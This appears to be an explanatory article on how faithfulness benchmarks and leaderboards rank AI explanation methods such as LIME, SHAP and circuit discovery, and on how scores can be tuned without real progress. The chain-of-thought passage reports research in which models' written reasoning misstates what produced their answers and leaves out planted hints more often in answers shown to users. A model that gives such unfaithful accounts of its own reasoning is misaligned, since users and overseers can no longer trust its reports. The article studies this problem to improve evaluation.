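# Faithfulness leaderboards for explanation methods, and whether they separate real progress from tuning to the benchmark

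## What do explanation methods claim, and when is an explanation faithful?

An explanation method takes an AI model and an input, or a whole task, and returns an account of what produced the model's output. People who rely on a model's answer may want to know what it was based on, but neural networks are hard to read. A modern language model computes its answer using billions of learned numbers, none of which is labeled. In an early example, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The paper's explanation method traced the classifier's predictions to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either topic.

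That discovery is useful only if the explanation was right about the classifier. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the model's output. A faithfulness leaderboard is a public table that ranks explanation methods by this property.

### What the methods return

We will use two small examples. In the first, a sentiment classifier reads the film review "I like this movie. The acting is great." and gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.7. In the second, a language model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

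LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes thousands of copies of the review with random words deleted and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The user gets a short list of words and their weights, perhaps with positive weights for "great" and "like". The claim is only that the classifier behaves roughly like the weighted sum on texts close to this review. A word that matters here may be irrelevant to the classifier in general, and vice versa.

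*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also assigns a number to each word, but the numbers must add up to the gap between the classifier's average output and its output on this review. Suppose the average is 0.5, knowing only "like" raises it to 0.6, knowing only "great" raises it to 0.65, and knowing both raises it to 0.7. If "like" comes first, each word adds 0.1. If "great" comes first, it adds 0.15 and "like" adds only 0.05. SHAP averages each word's contribution over the two orderings, so "great" gets 0.125 and "like" gets 0.075, which sum to the gap of 0.2.

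Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has three properties at once. The credits sum to the output, an absent feature gets none, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. This division is unique only after someone has decided how to define the classifier's output when a word is missing, since most models cannot take an incomplete input. The computation also grows quickly, because eight words have 256 subsets and each further word doubles the number. In practice, SHAP therefore works from samples, though for a linear model with independent features a one-line formula gives the credits directly.

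LIME and the general-purpose form of SHAP need only the model's inputs and outputs, while attribution patching also uses its activations, the numbers that its internal components output. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of activation patching. To apply activation patching to the apple sentence, a researcher writes a counterfactual input, a second prompt changed in one respect: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", which should end in "John". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the second prompt, then measures the change in the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". A large change means that the component carries information about who is giving to whom.

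Every component needs a separate run, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimated the effects of all the swaps at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the slope of the output with respect to each activation. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda put the speed-up at about 30,000 times. Each component gets a score, and the highest-scoring ones make up a candidate circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out the behaviour. Nanda recommended using the technique to generate hypotheses that stricter tests could then check. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates correlated weakly with the real effects of the swaps (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the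 error to non-linear behaviour in the layers after the patched component.

Attention heads and neurons are awkward units for an explanation because a single one often does several unrelated jobs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a sparse sum of learned directions called features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) treats these features as parts of the model, along with an error term for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and scores each one with attribution patching or a more accurate variant. For the apple sentence, such a method might return a feature that a person has labelled "name that has already appeared twice". That explanation includes two claims, that the feature drives the answer and that the label describes the feature correctly. On subject-verb agreement in a small model, fewer than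 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. The comparison is uneven because each error term is a whole vector, whereas a neuron's activation is a single number.

Chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, such as "John is the one giving, so the apple goes to Mary." The model writes this text itself, without any outside measurement, and a reader who takes it as an explanation assumes that the written steps led to the answer. Experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, summarised in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), found that the steps are often a justification after the fact. A common test plants a hint in the question, picks out the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and checks whether the reasoning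 mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against reading too much into a failure on this test, since reasoning can leave out the hint and still be faithful. Results also depend on which text is checked. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a rough keyword count found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 95.5% of the time in its thinking and 72.5% of the time in the answer shown to users, and most of the other models had wider gaps.

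### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

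They also imagine a system to show how much the two can differ. It highlights random content words in a text when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. For the film review, it might highlight "movie" and "acting" for a correct prediction and the full stops for a mistaken one. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

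*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes a study in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to give minimal attention to words like "he" and "she" while its predictions still relied on gender. Anyone who took the attention weights as an explanation would have thought the model had no gender bias.

An odd-looking explanation is just as hard to interpret. If a method reports that the classifier relied on "the" and "is" in the film review, the method may have failed, or the classifier may really depend on those words because of a quirk in its training data. The explanation alone doesn't show which is true. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that faithfulness tests should not use human judgement of explanations at all. In their view, people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need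 one. They also exclude human-written correct answers, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

Jacovi and Goldberg's other proposal, to judge faithfulness by degree, matters more for leaderboards because a ranking needs a graded measure. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will disagree with the model on some input. They therefore call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". The degree of faithfulness might differ between tasks, models or regions of the input space, so a ranking might not hold beyond those it was tested on. For example, a method can be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

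### The missing answer key

Ranking image classifiers is simple in principle, because people can say which photographs contain a dog. Explanations of a trained network usually have no such answer key. Researchers can read every weight and activation of an open model, and Lyu and colleagues point out that a copy of all the weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, though no one could use it. But researchers still lack a correct summary, at the explanation's level of detail, to compare the explanation with.

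A model's behaviour does not supply an answer key for explanations of it, because different computations can produce the same behaviour. Two sorting algorithms, for example, can return the same list for every input by different steps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several possible interpretations of a single circuit. For some questions, then, there may be no unique correct answer to score an explanation against.

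Some of the methods' claims can be checked exactly. A researcher with enough computing time can carry out the swaps whose effects attribution patching estimates and compare the numbers. This shows whether the estimate was accurate, but not whether the highest-scoring components make up the mechanism. Benchmarks test this wider claim with proxies for faithfulness, of which there are many. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) collected 362 publications on automatic evaluation and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. Three kinds of proxy recur on the leaderboards.

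If an explanation has found the words that matter, deleting them should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. In an example from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), deleting the highlighted words from the film review lowers the classifier's confidence in "positive" from 0.7 to 0.4, for a score of 0.3. To test a circuit, the evaluator instead overwrites everything outside it and checks whether the model still prefers "Mary". The weakness of deleting words is that the remaining text does not resemble anything people write, so some of the drop may come from its strangeness.

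One way to test an explanation method is to **build a model whose mechanism is known**. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers on book and DVD reviews and limited each classifier to at most ten words per review, so they knew exactly which words counted. LIME recovered over 90% of them. For language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a network to do the Mary-and-John task through a circuit they had specified. These tests have an answer key, but only for models much simpler than the ones people want explained, and a method that passes may still fail on the more complex models.

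**Test whether the explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs.** *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has one model guess how another will answer altered versions of a question, first without the second model's explanation and then with it. The score, called simulatability gain, is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

This test can be used on an unusually wide range of explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it both to word-importance scores rewritten as sentences and to models' explanations of their own answers. The predictor can also be a person, as in some experiments in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). The test's weakness is that the score depends on the predictor. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from specially trained models helped weak predictors but misled strong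 ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

The choice of proxy for faithfulness can determine which explanation method ranks first. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks each faithfulness criterion into the comparisons it makes, how it assesses them, and how it combines the results. Criteria that differ in these choices can rank the same explanations differently. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

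### Benchmarks, leaderboards and splits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules that lets researchers compare methods on equal terms. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, tests methods that look inside language models, and is the source of the apple sentence. A leaderboard is the public table of results on a benchmark, usually open to newcomers, and each submission is called an entry. In MIB's competition for circuits, an entry consists of either an importance score for every component or nine finished circuits, the smallest limited to 0.1% of the model's components and the largest to 50%. The organisers score the circuits that a method produced, but they do not rerun the method.

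MIB's entrants all explain the same language models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The models are frozen, so entrants can't raise their scores by changing the model instead of the explanation.

The data come in four splits. Entrants find their circuits on the training split, adjust their method's settings on the validation split, and can check their progress on the public test split as often as they like. The organisers run uploaded entries on the private test split, which entrants never see. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a community competition held on MIB and lists the size of each split. The Mary-and-John task has 10,000 examples each for training and validation and 1,000 in each test split. Its private split uses names and objects that appear in neither the training data nor the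 public test. The multiple-choice task about the colours of objects has 110 training examples and 50 in each of the other splits, few enough for a handful of unusual questions to move a score.

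## Why is it not enough for each paper to test its own method?

Researchers who propose a new explanation method usually choose the test for it themselves. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, complain that researchers often invent a metric as a by-product of a new method, to show off its advantages. This matters more because explanation methods often contradict each other about the same prediction.

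### Methods that contradict each other

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a contradiction between two explanations. Almost all said the raw numbers could not be compared, because LIME's weights and SHAP's credits mean different things. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Twenty-one of the 25 had run into disagreements of some kind. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed about a past bankruptcy, with one showing that it pushed towards refusal and the other that it pushed away from it.

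Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and the general-purpose form of SHAP, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They gave the sampling-based methods enough samples that more would barely have changed the explanations, so random noise accounts for little of the disagreement they found. One neural network rated defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features. For several defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation). For news articles, they compared each method's 11 highest-ranked words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words held the same position in both lists.

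On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of an image (rank correlation 0.90), but two methods that score single pixels using the gradient of the model's output hardly agreed (0.001).

In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work, and only two of the fourteen proposed using a metric to settle them.

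Explanation methods also disagree on newer models. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) tested five methods on a classifier of medical abstracts. SHAP and LIME agreed most on average, but the overlap between their top words was only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one correctly classified abstract, no word appeared on all five methods' lists of top words. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found milder disagreement in credit-risk data. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh for SHAP.

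Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model's output is 3a + b, and one input has a = 1 and b = 10. Raising a by one adds 3 to the output, while raising b by one adds 1, so a method that measures sensitivity ranks a first. But b supplied 10 of the output's 13, so a method that measures contribution ranks b first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most reported disagreements are of this kind. A disagreement is informative only when the methods share choices such as the baseline and the way of altering inputs, because otherwise they are calculating different things. Comparing explanations with each other therefore can't show which to trust. Someone has to decide which quantity matters and check each explanation against the model.

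### Three circuit papers, three yardsticks

Researchers who propose new methods run faithfulness checks, but they choose different ones. Three recent papers on finding circuits all tested GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task, but their results still can't be ranked against each other.

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) adds adjustable noise to each component of a model. It trains the noise levels to be as high as possible while changing the model's output as little as possible, and the components with the least noise form the circuit. In one of the paper's main tests, IBCircuit came closer than three rival methods to a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. On another task, which asks for a year later than a given one, it did worse than ACDC, a method that tests the model's connections one by one and removes those that barely matter. Bian and colleagues also kept only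 the circuit, overwrote everything else with activations from altered prompts, and measured the logit difference.

In *S3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) instead remove the circuit, leave the rest of the model running and measure how far accuracy falls. Removing their circuits, which averaged 76 components, cut GPT-2's accuracy by 96%. Activation patching, the best competing method, chose about 39 components, and removing those cut accuracy by 71%.

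Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent that cuts connections out of the model until a small circuit is left. The score is

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut.

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. KL compares the circuit's next-word predictions with the full model's, and KL_cut compares the full model's predictions with those of a model with every connection cut. If KL is 0.2 and KL_cut is 4, f is 0.95. f is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an empty circuit.

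| Paper | What the circuit consists of | What the test measures | Mary-and-John result on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bian and colleagues | Attention heads, or connections | Match with a hand-made circuit; logit difference with only the circuit kept | Closer match than three rivals (attention heads) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Attention heads and single neurons | Loss of accuracy when the circuit is removed | 96% loss, 76 components |
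| Khadka | Connections | f, with only the circuit kept | f = 0.96, 1,123 connections |

There is no way to convert 76 components into 1,123 connections, or a 96% loss of accuracy into an f of 0.96. Two of the papers compared their methods with ACDC, but on different measures. IBCircuit matched the hand-made circuit better than ACDC did, while ACDC found smaller circuits than Khadka's agent on nine of ten behaviours. It doesn't follow that IBCircuit would beat the agent, because a circuit can resemble the hand-made one and still reproduce the model's predictions poorly.

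Keeping only a circuit and removing it are also different tests. Suppose a model has two copies of the same mechanism, and either is enough to do the task. A method that finds one copy scores perfectly when evaluators keep only that circuit. When they remove it, the other copy still does the task, so accuracy doesn't change and the method appears to have found nothing.

Redundancy of this kind might explain part of a conflict between two of the papers. When Zheng and colleagues ran IBCircuit themselves, it found no usable circuit in GPT-2, and removing the circuits it found in two larger models did not reduce accuracy. They also found that methods of its type recovered little of the hand-made circuit, although Bian and colleagues had reported IBCircuit ahead on that comparison. Redundancy can't explain this second result, but the two teams' setups did differ. Zheng and colleagues let every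 method choose single neurons as well as attention heads, while Bian and colleagues' comparison used heads alone. The papers don't settle whether IBCircuit is weak or the re-run was unfair to it. The hand-made circuit isn't a neutral standard either, because several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, as Méloux and colleagues showed.

A shared leaderboard such as MIB deals with much of this by fixing the models, prompts and scoring rules for everyone.

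### The case against shared scores

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good once people start aiming at it. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, looked for this effect on the leaderboard of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Each system returns an answer and the Wikipedia sentences that support it, and the leaderboard ranks systems by how well both match a human-made answer key. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones. The correlation between these ratings and the official score, measured over successive 12-month windows, began as moderately positive and declined, in some cases below zero.

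This is only indirect evidence about faithfulness leaderboards. The ratings measure how helpful people found the explanations, and Schuff and colleagues explicitly assume that the explanations are faithful. With ten systems, each window also contains only a few. The decline may not come from tuning, since later systems may have had similar scores, which would make their order harder to predict.

Goodhart's law also applies to researchers who test their own methods. Khadka trained the agent on f and then reported f, and Bian and colleagues trained IBCircuit to reduce a KL divergence that they also reported. Khadka recognised the danger and added other checks, such as whether the circuits contained the components that earlier researchers had identified. The organisers of a shared leaderboard could run such checks on every entry. Schuff and colleagues suggest using several scores alongside human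 ratings, which is an argument against relying on one number but not against sharing the test.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that researchers are building and comparing methods before agreeing on what an explanation should achieve. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined their goal. The choice of faithfulness test can decide which method ranks first, so it's unclear what first place on a leaderboard means until researchers define what an explanation must do.

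Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research can't rely on the precedent of deep learning, which advanced for years before anyone had a good theory of it. They point out that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, because its predictions kept getting more accurate, and argue that explanation research has nothing comparable. They reject a single universal benchmark and want each evaluation to specify the task and the people who will use the explanation. They mainly criticize methods that promise to help users, and they exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding, which includes much of the work on circuits.

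Shared measures help researchers discover which definitions of faithfulness are bad. Pixel Flipping, a common test of explanations for image classifiers, covers an image's pixels in the order that an explanation ranks them and gives higher scores to explanations that make the classifier fail sooner. Wang and Wang found that a random ranking beat GradCAM, a widely used method for highlighting image regions, on this test. A random ranking explains nothing, so the scores must depend on something other than faithfulness.

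Wang and Wang found a different flaw in the Pointing Game, which checks whether the pixel that an explanation ranks highest lies on the object in the picture. They took a simple classifier of handwritten digits whose exact workings they knew and changed its weights so that the top left corner always counted most. This raised the classifier's score for every digit equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The correct explanation now pointed at the corner. Its Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0% because the test measures how plausible an explanation looks rather than how faithful it is to the classifier.

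Outsiders found both flaws because the tests were precise enough to run on a case where they knew the answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept part of this, writing that failed evaluations often reveal badly specified goals and that research need not begin with definitions. But a leaderboard won't expose a bad definition unless somebody submits the random ranking and publishes the result.

### Three ways to raise a score

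Even with a sensible shared test, a method can score higher without getting better at explaining models. This can happen in three ways, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

Sample tuning means fitting a method to the particular test examples, which does not improve its results on new examples of the same kind. For example, a team might try 200 settings of its method on the same 50 questions about the colours of objects and submit the best one. On 50 new colour questions, the method does no better than it did before tuning.

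Metric tuning produces gains on the official score that don't appear on other reasonable measures of faithfulness. For example, a method learns to highlight the words whose deletion leaves a film review most garbled, so deleting the highlighted words lowers the classifier's confidence more than before. The gain disappears when evaluators replace those words with neutral ones instead of deleting them.

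A similar problem appeared in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), which trained language models to explain their own answers in agreement with LIME's word scores. The improvement held up in subject areas outside the training data, so testing on new data would not have revealed the problem. But it mostly failed to carry over to scores from SHAP or from integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the model's output as the input changes from blank to the real one. Training models to match integrated gradients had the same limitation.

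Task tuning produces gains that hold on the benchmark's tasks and models but not on others. For example, a team notices that attention heads account for most of the model's performance on the Mary-and-John task and builds a method that ignores everything else. The method ranks first on that task but does worse than older methods on arithmetic, where other parts of the model matter more. Its explanations of the Mary-and-John task may still be better on every measure, even on new prompts. The score misleads only if people take it as evidence of how well the method explains models in general.

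## How do leaderboards for LIME, SHAP and similar methods keep score?

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues (2022) introduced what they called the first public leaderboards for methods that, like LIME and SHAP, give each feature of an input a number. The leaderboards cover one synthetic dataset and five real tables of data about people, such as German credit applicants, homeowners applying for a line of credit (HELOC), and adults earning more or less than $50,000 a year (Adult Income).

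Agarwal and colleagues trained two models on each dataset and froze them. One is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and turns the sum into a probability. The other is a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each combination of dataset and model has its own leaderboard.

Entrants load the data and model with OpenXAI's code, run their method, compute the scores, and submit the scores and the method's code by web form. The organisers check both before adding the method to a board. Entrants have the test data and the scoring code from the start, so nothing in this procedure prevents sample tuning. The check would not catch it, because a tuned entry's code would reproduce its winning score. MIB closes this gap with its private test set.

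The leaderboards started with LIME, SHAP and four methods that use the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. The plain gradient method reports these slopes unchanged. SmoothGrad averages them over many slightly noisy copies of the input, gradient × input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, and integrated gradients adds them up between a baseline input and the real one. Agarwal and colleagues also scored a random ranking of the features to show what score a method can get without using any information about the model.

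### Agreement with the coefficients

A logistic regression comes with an answer key of sorts, its own coefficients. The model computes

p = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b),

where the w's are the coefficients and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Six of OpenXAI's eight faithfulness metrics compare an explanation with the w's. The simplest is feature agreement:

FA(K) = (number of features in both the explanation's top K and the coefficients' top K) / K.

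Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both top-K lists. Sign agreement requires the same sign instead, and signed rank agreement requires both. OpenXAI computes these three metrics and feature agreement for every K and reports the area under each curve. The other two metrics compare the full rankings, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order.

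The plain gradient is almost guaranteed a top score on these metrics. For a logistic regression, the slope for feature i is p(1 − p)wᵢ, so for any single prediction the gradient is the list of coefficients times a constant. Its rank correlation on HELOC is 1.0. SHAP scores 0.384 because it also accounts for the applicant's feature values, which the coefficients don't reflect. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP's credit for a feature is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, so a feature with a large coefficient gets no credit if the applicant is average on it.

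Integrated gradients also scores 1.0, which is odd. The standard version multiplies the summed slopes by the feature's distance from the baseline, so it should lose agreement for the same reason as SHAP. OpenXAI's version probably leaves that step out.

The sign scores are stranger, because on HELOC the gradient gets 0.469 for sign agreement and LIME gets 0.929. Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the gradient must have the same sign as the coefficient for every feature, so the error must be in how the benchmark computed or compared the signs. The code may have taken the gradient of the probability of each applicant's own class, which would flip every sign for about half of the applicants. Agarwal and colleagues, however, present results like this as a way to find the limitations of explanation methods.

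### The prediction gap

The other two faithfulness metrics need no answer key, so they work for the neural network as well. Each adds a little random noise to some of the features and measures how far the prediction moves:

PGI = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ], with noise on the explanation's top k features,

PGU = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ], with noise on all the other features.

f(x) is the predicted probability, x′ is the noisy copy, and E is the average over many noisy copies. A good explanation has a large gap when noise is added to the important features (PGI) and a small gap when it is added to the unimportant ones (PGU). OpenXAI again takes the area under the curve over all values of k.

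These are the results that Agarwal and colleagues published for the logistic regression on Adult Income:

| Method | Rank correlation with coefficients | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1.0 | 0.485 | 0.082 |
| LIME | 0.921 | 0.420 | 0.269 |
| Gradient × input | 0.281 | 0.395 | 0.193 |
| SHAP | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.205 |
| Random ranking | 0.0 | 0.326 | 0.282 |
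| Gradient | 1.0 | 0.297 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.0 | 0.297 | 0.392 |

By definition, PGI depends only on which features a method ranks highest, so two methods that rank the features identically should tie. SmoothGrad and the gradient both rank them exactly as the coefficients do, yet SmoothGrad comes first and the gradient finishes behind the random ranking. Their sign scores differ (0.741 for SmoothGrad, 0.138 for the gradient), so the code may have sorted features by signed value instead of absolute value. If so, the order of this leaderboard partly reflects a sign convention.

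HELOC has a plainer mistake. In the paper's table, SmoothGrad leads on both gaps, with a PGI of 0.177 and a PGU of 0.054, while LIME is last on both, behind the random ranking. The OpenXAI website shows the same numbers under the opposite headings, which puts LIME first and SmoothGrad last. Agarwal and colleagues also name LIME as the winner on HELOC in their text. The website's headings are probably the wrong ones, because SmoothGrad leads on both gaps on every other board for a logistic regression. A copy of the site from January 2026 still had the error. A shared leaderboard lets outsiders find mistakes like these if they check the numbers.

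### How the test can choose the winner

Even without coding errors, the choice of test can determine how explanation methods rank. For example, suppose the model is f = 2x₁ + x₂, and an input has x₁ 0.1 above its average and x₂ 3 above its average. The gradient is (2, 1), which ranks x₁ first. SHAP gives 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for x₁ and 1 × 3 = 3 for x₂, which ranks x₂ first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the output's sensitivity to each feature and SHAP measures each feature's contribution to the output. The SHAP values add up to 3.2, the amount by which this output exceeds the average one.

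| Test | Gradient | SHAP | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the top-ranked feature by 0.1 | Output changes by 0.2 | Output changes by 0.1 | Gradient |
| Reset the top-ranked feature to its average | Output changes by 0.2 | Output changes by 3 | SHAP |
| Compare the order with the coefficients | Same order | Reversed | Gradient |
| Check whether the numbers add up to 3.2 | 3 | 3.2 | SHAP |

The last test measures a property called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods guaranteeing completeness pass this test automatically, much as the gradient agrees with the coefficients of a logistic regression.

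Moving both features by the same amount also assumes they share a scale. If x₁ is a length and someone converts it from metres to centimetres, its slope falls from 2 to 0.02 and the gradient ranks x₂ first. SHAP's credits stay the same, because the distance from the average grows a hundredfold while the slope shrinks by the same factor.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear models in general, using the Deletion test. Deletion is a close relative of Pixel Flipping that replaces features in order of importance and rates a method higher the faster the model's score falls. If the replacement value is zero, the best possible methods include gradient × input and integrated gradients. If the test adds uniform noise instead, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Both results hold whatever the model's coefficients are.

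The effect also appears outside toy models. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. They replaced pixels with noise, a single colour, nearby pixels or altered versions of the image. The ranking of methods changed a good deal depending on the replacement, and they warn that someone could choose the replacement to favour a particular method.

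*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves outright reversals between any two of three common metrics: comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which delete or keep only an explanation's top words, and infidelity. Infidelity tests whether the explanation's numbers predict the effect of random changes I to the input:

infidelity = E[ (φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ],

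where φ is the list of importance scores and φ·I multiplies each score by the size of the change in that feature and adds up the results. Lower is better. In the example above the gradient's infidelity is exactly zero, since 2 and 1 are the true effects of a unit change. SHAP's credits predict that lowering x₁ by one unit will reduce the output by 0.2, when the real drop is 2.

### M4 and Compare-xAI

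OpenXAI covers only tables of data. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, extended the comparison to photographs and film reviews, with nine image classifiers and five language models. They used five metrics:

- MoRF ("most relevant first") masks the most important features step by step and measures the average fall in the predicted probability.
- ABPC also masks features in the opposite order, least important first, and measures the gap between the two curves.
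- Infidelity is the formula above.
- PScore measures how closely an explanation of one model resembles the average of the same method's explanations across many models.
- SynScore uses classifiers trained on images with painted patches that reverse the correct label, and checks whether the explanation points at the patch.

PScore has a drawback as a measure of faithfulness. If one model relies on an unusual cue, an accurate explanation of that model will differ from the average and lose points.

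On ResNet-50, Li and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric. Integrated gradients led on MoRF, SmoothGrad on infidelity, and GradCAM, the region-highlighting method, on the other three. A random ranking of pixels scored 0.599 on MoRF, not far below GradCAM's 0.628, but only 0.008 on ABPC, where GradCAM scored 0.424. Covering pixels in any order ruins the classifier's prediction, so even a random ranking scores well on MoRF. ABPC compares two orders of covering the same image, which cancels most of this damage.

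Li and colleagues then computed how the metrics correlate across all pairs of models and methods. MoRF and ABPC correlate at only 0.29, even though they are computed in much the same way. ABPC and PScore correlate at 0.58. PScore and infidelity correlate at −0.59, which is about the same level of agreement, because lower infidelity is better. MoRF and PScore are almost uncorrelated (−0.006). If the metrics all measured one underlying quality with a little noise, they should agree more than this.

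Li and colleagues put the five metrics on a common scale and combined them into a single ranking. On photographs, BT, a method that estimates how Transformer networks pass information between layers, came first on all four Transformer classifiers. On film reviews, integrated gradients came first on two of the five language models, LIME on two and BT on one. SmoothGrad, which led most of OpenXAI's boards, came last on all five. Li and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's noise is hard to set at the right level for text, where it has to be added to the numerical representations of words.

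Li and colleagues caution that LIME's good results on text could partly reflect its similarity to two of the metrics, MoRF and ABPC. LIME deletes words and measures how the output changes, and these metrics do nearly the same. The similarity doesn't fully explain the results, because LIME also did well on the other metrics. M4 includes no method that divides credit the way SHAP does, so it can't be used to compare SHAP with LIME.

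*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) collects 22 small tests from earlier papers, each with a dataset, a model and a pattern that any good explanation should show, rather than a numerical answer key. In one test, the model outputs 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever and 0 otherwise, and a method passes if it gives the two symptoms equal importance. In another, the model adds 10 for a cough, so the method must give the cough more importance. Other tests check whether someone can deliberately fool the method, or whether correlated features distort its results.

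Belaid and colleagues average the test scores, which range from 0 to 1, into five categories and then into one number. They run each of more than 16 methods once, with its default settings, because that is how most people use them. This also prevents a team from searching for settings that suit the tests, although it could still choose its defaults with the tests in mind.

No method passed everything, and half of them scored between 0.70 and 0.85 overall. Belaid and colleagues put the scores of individual methods on a website and discuss none of them in the paper. Small differences between overall scores mean little, because two methods with the same score may have passed different tests. On average, a method qualifies for about 12 of the 22 tests, depending on what kinds of model it can handle. The overall average also hides large differences between categories, with a gap of 72 percentage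 points between a typical method's best and worst.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

MoRF probably gives a random ranking a generous score because, as with deleted words, some of the drop may come from how unusual the remaining input is. If an evaluator covers a dog's face with grey squares and the classifier's confidence collapses, the face may have been the evidence, or the classifier may never have seen grey squares in training. Hooker and colleagues, as summarised by Picard and colleagues, objected that a removal test can't distinguish between these two causes.

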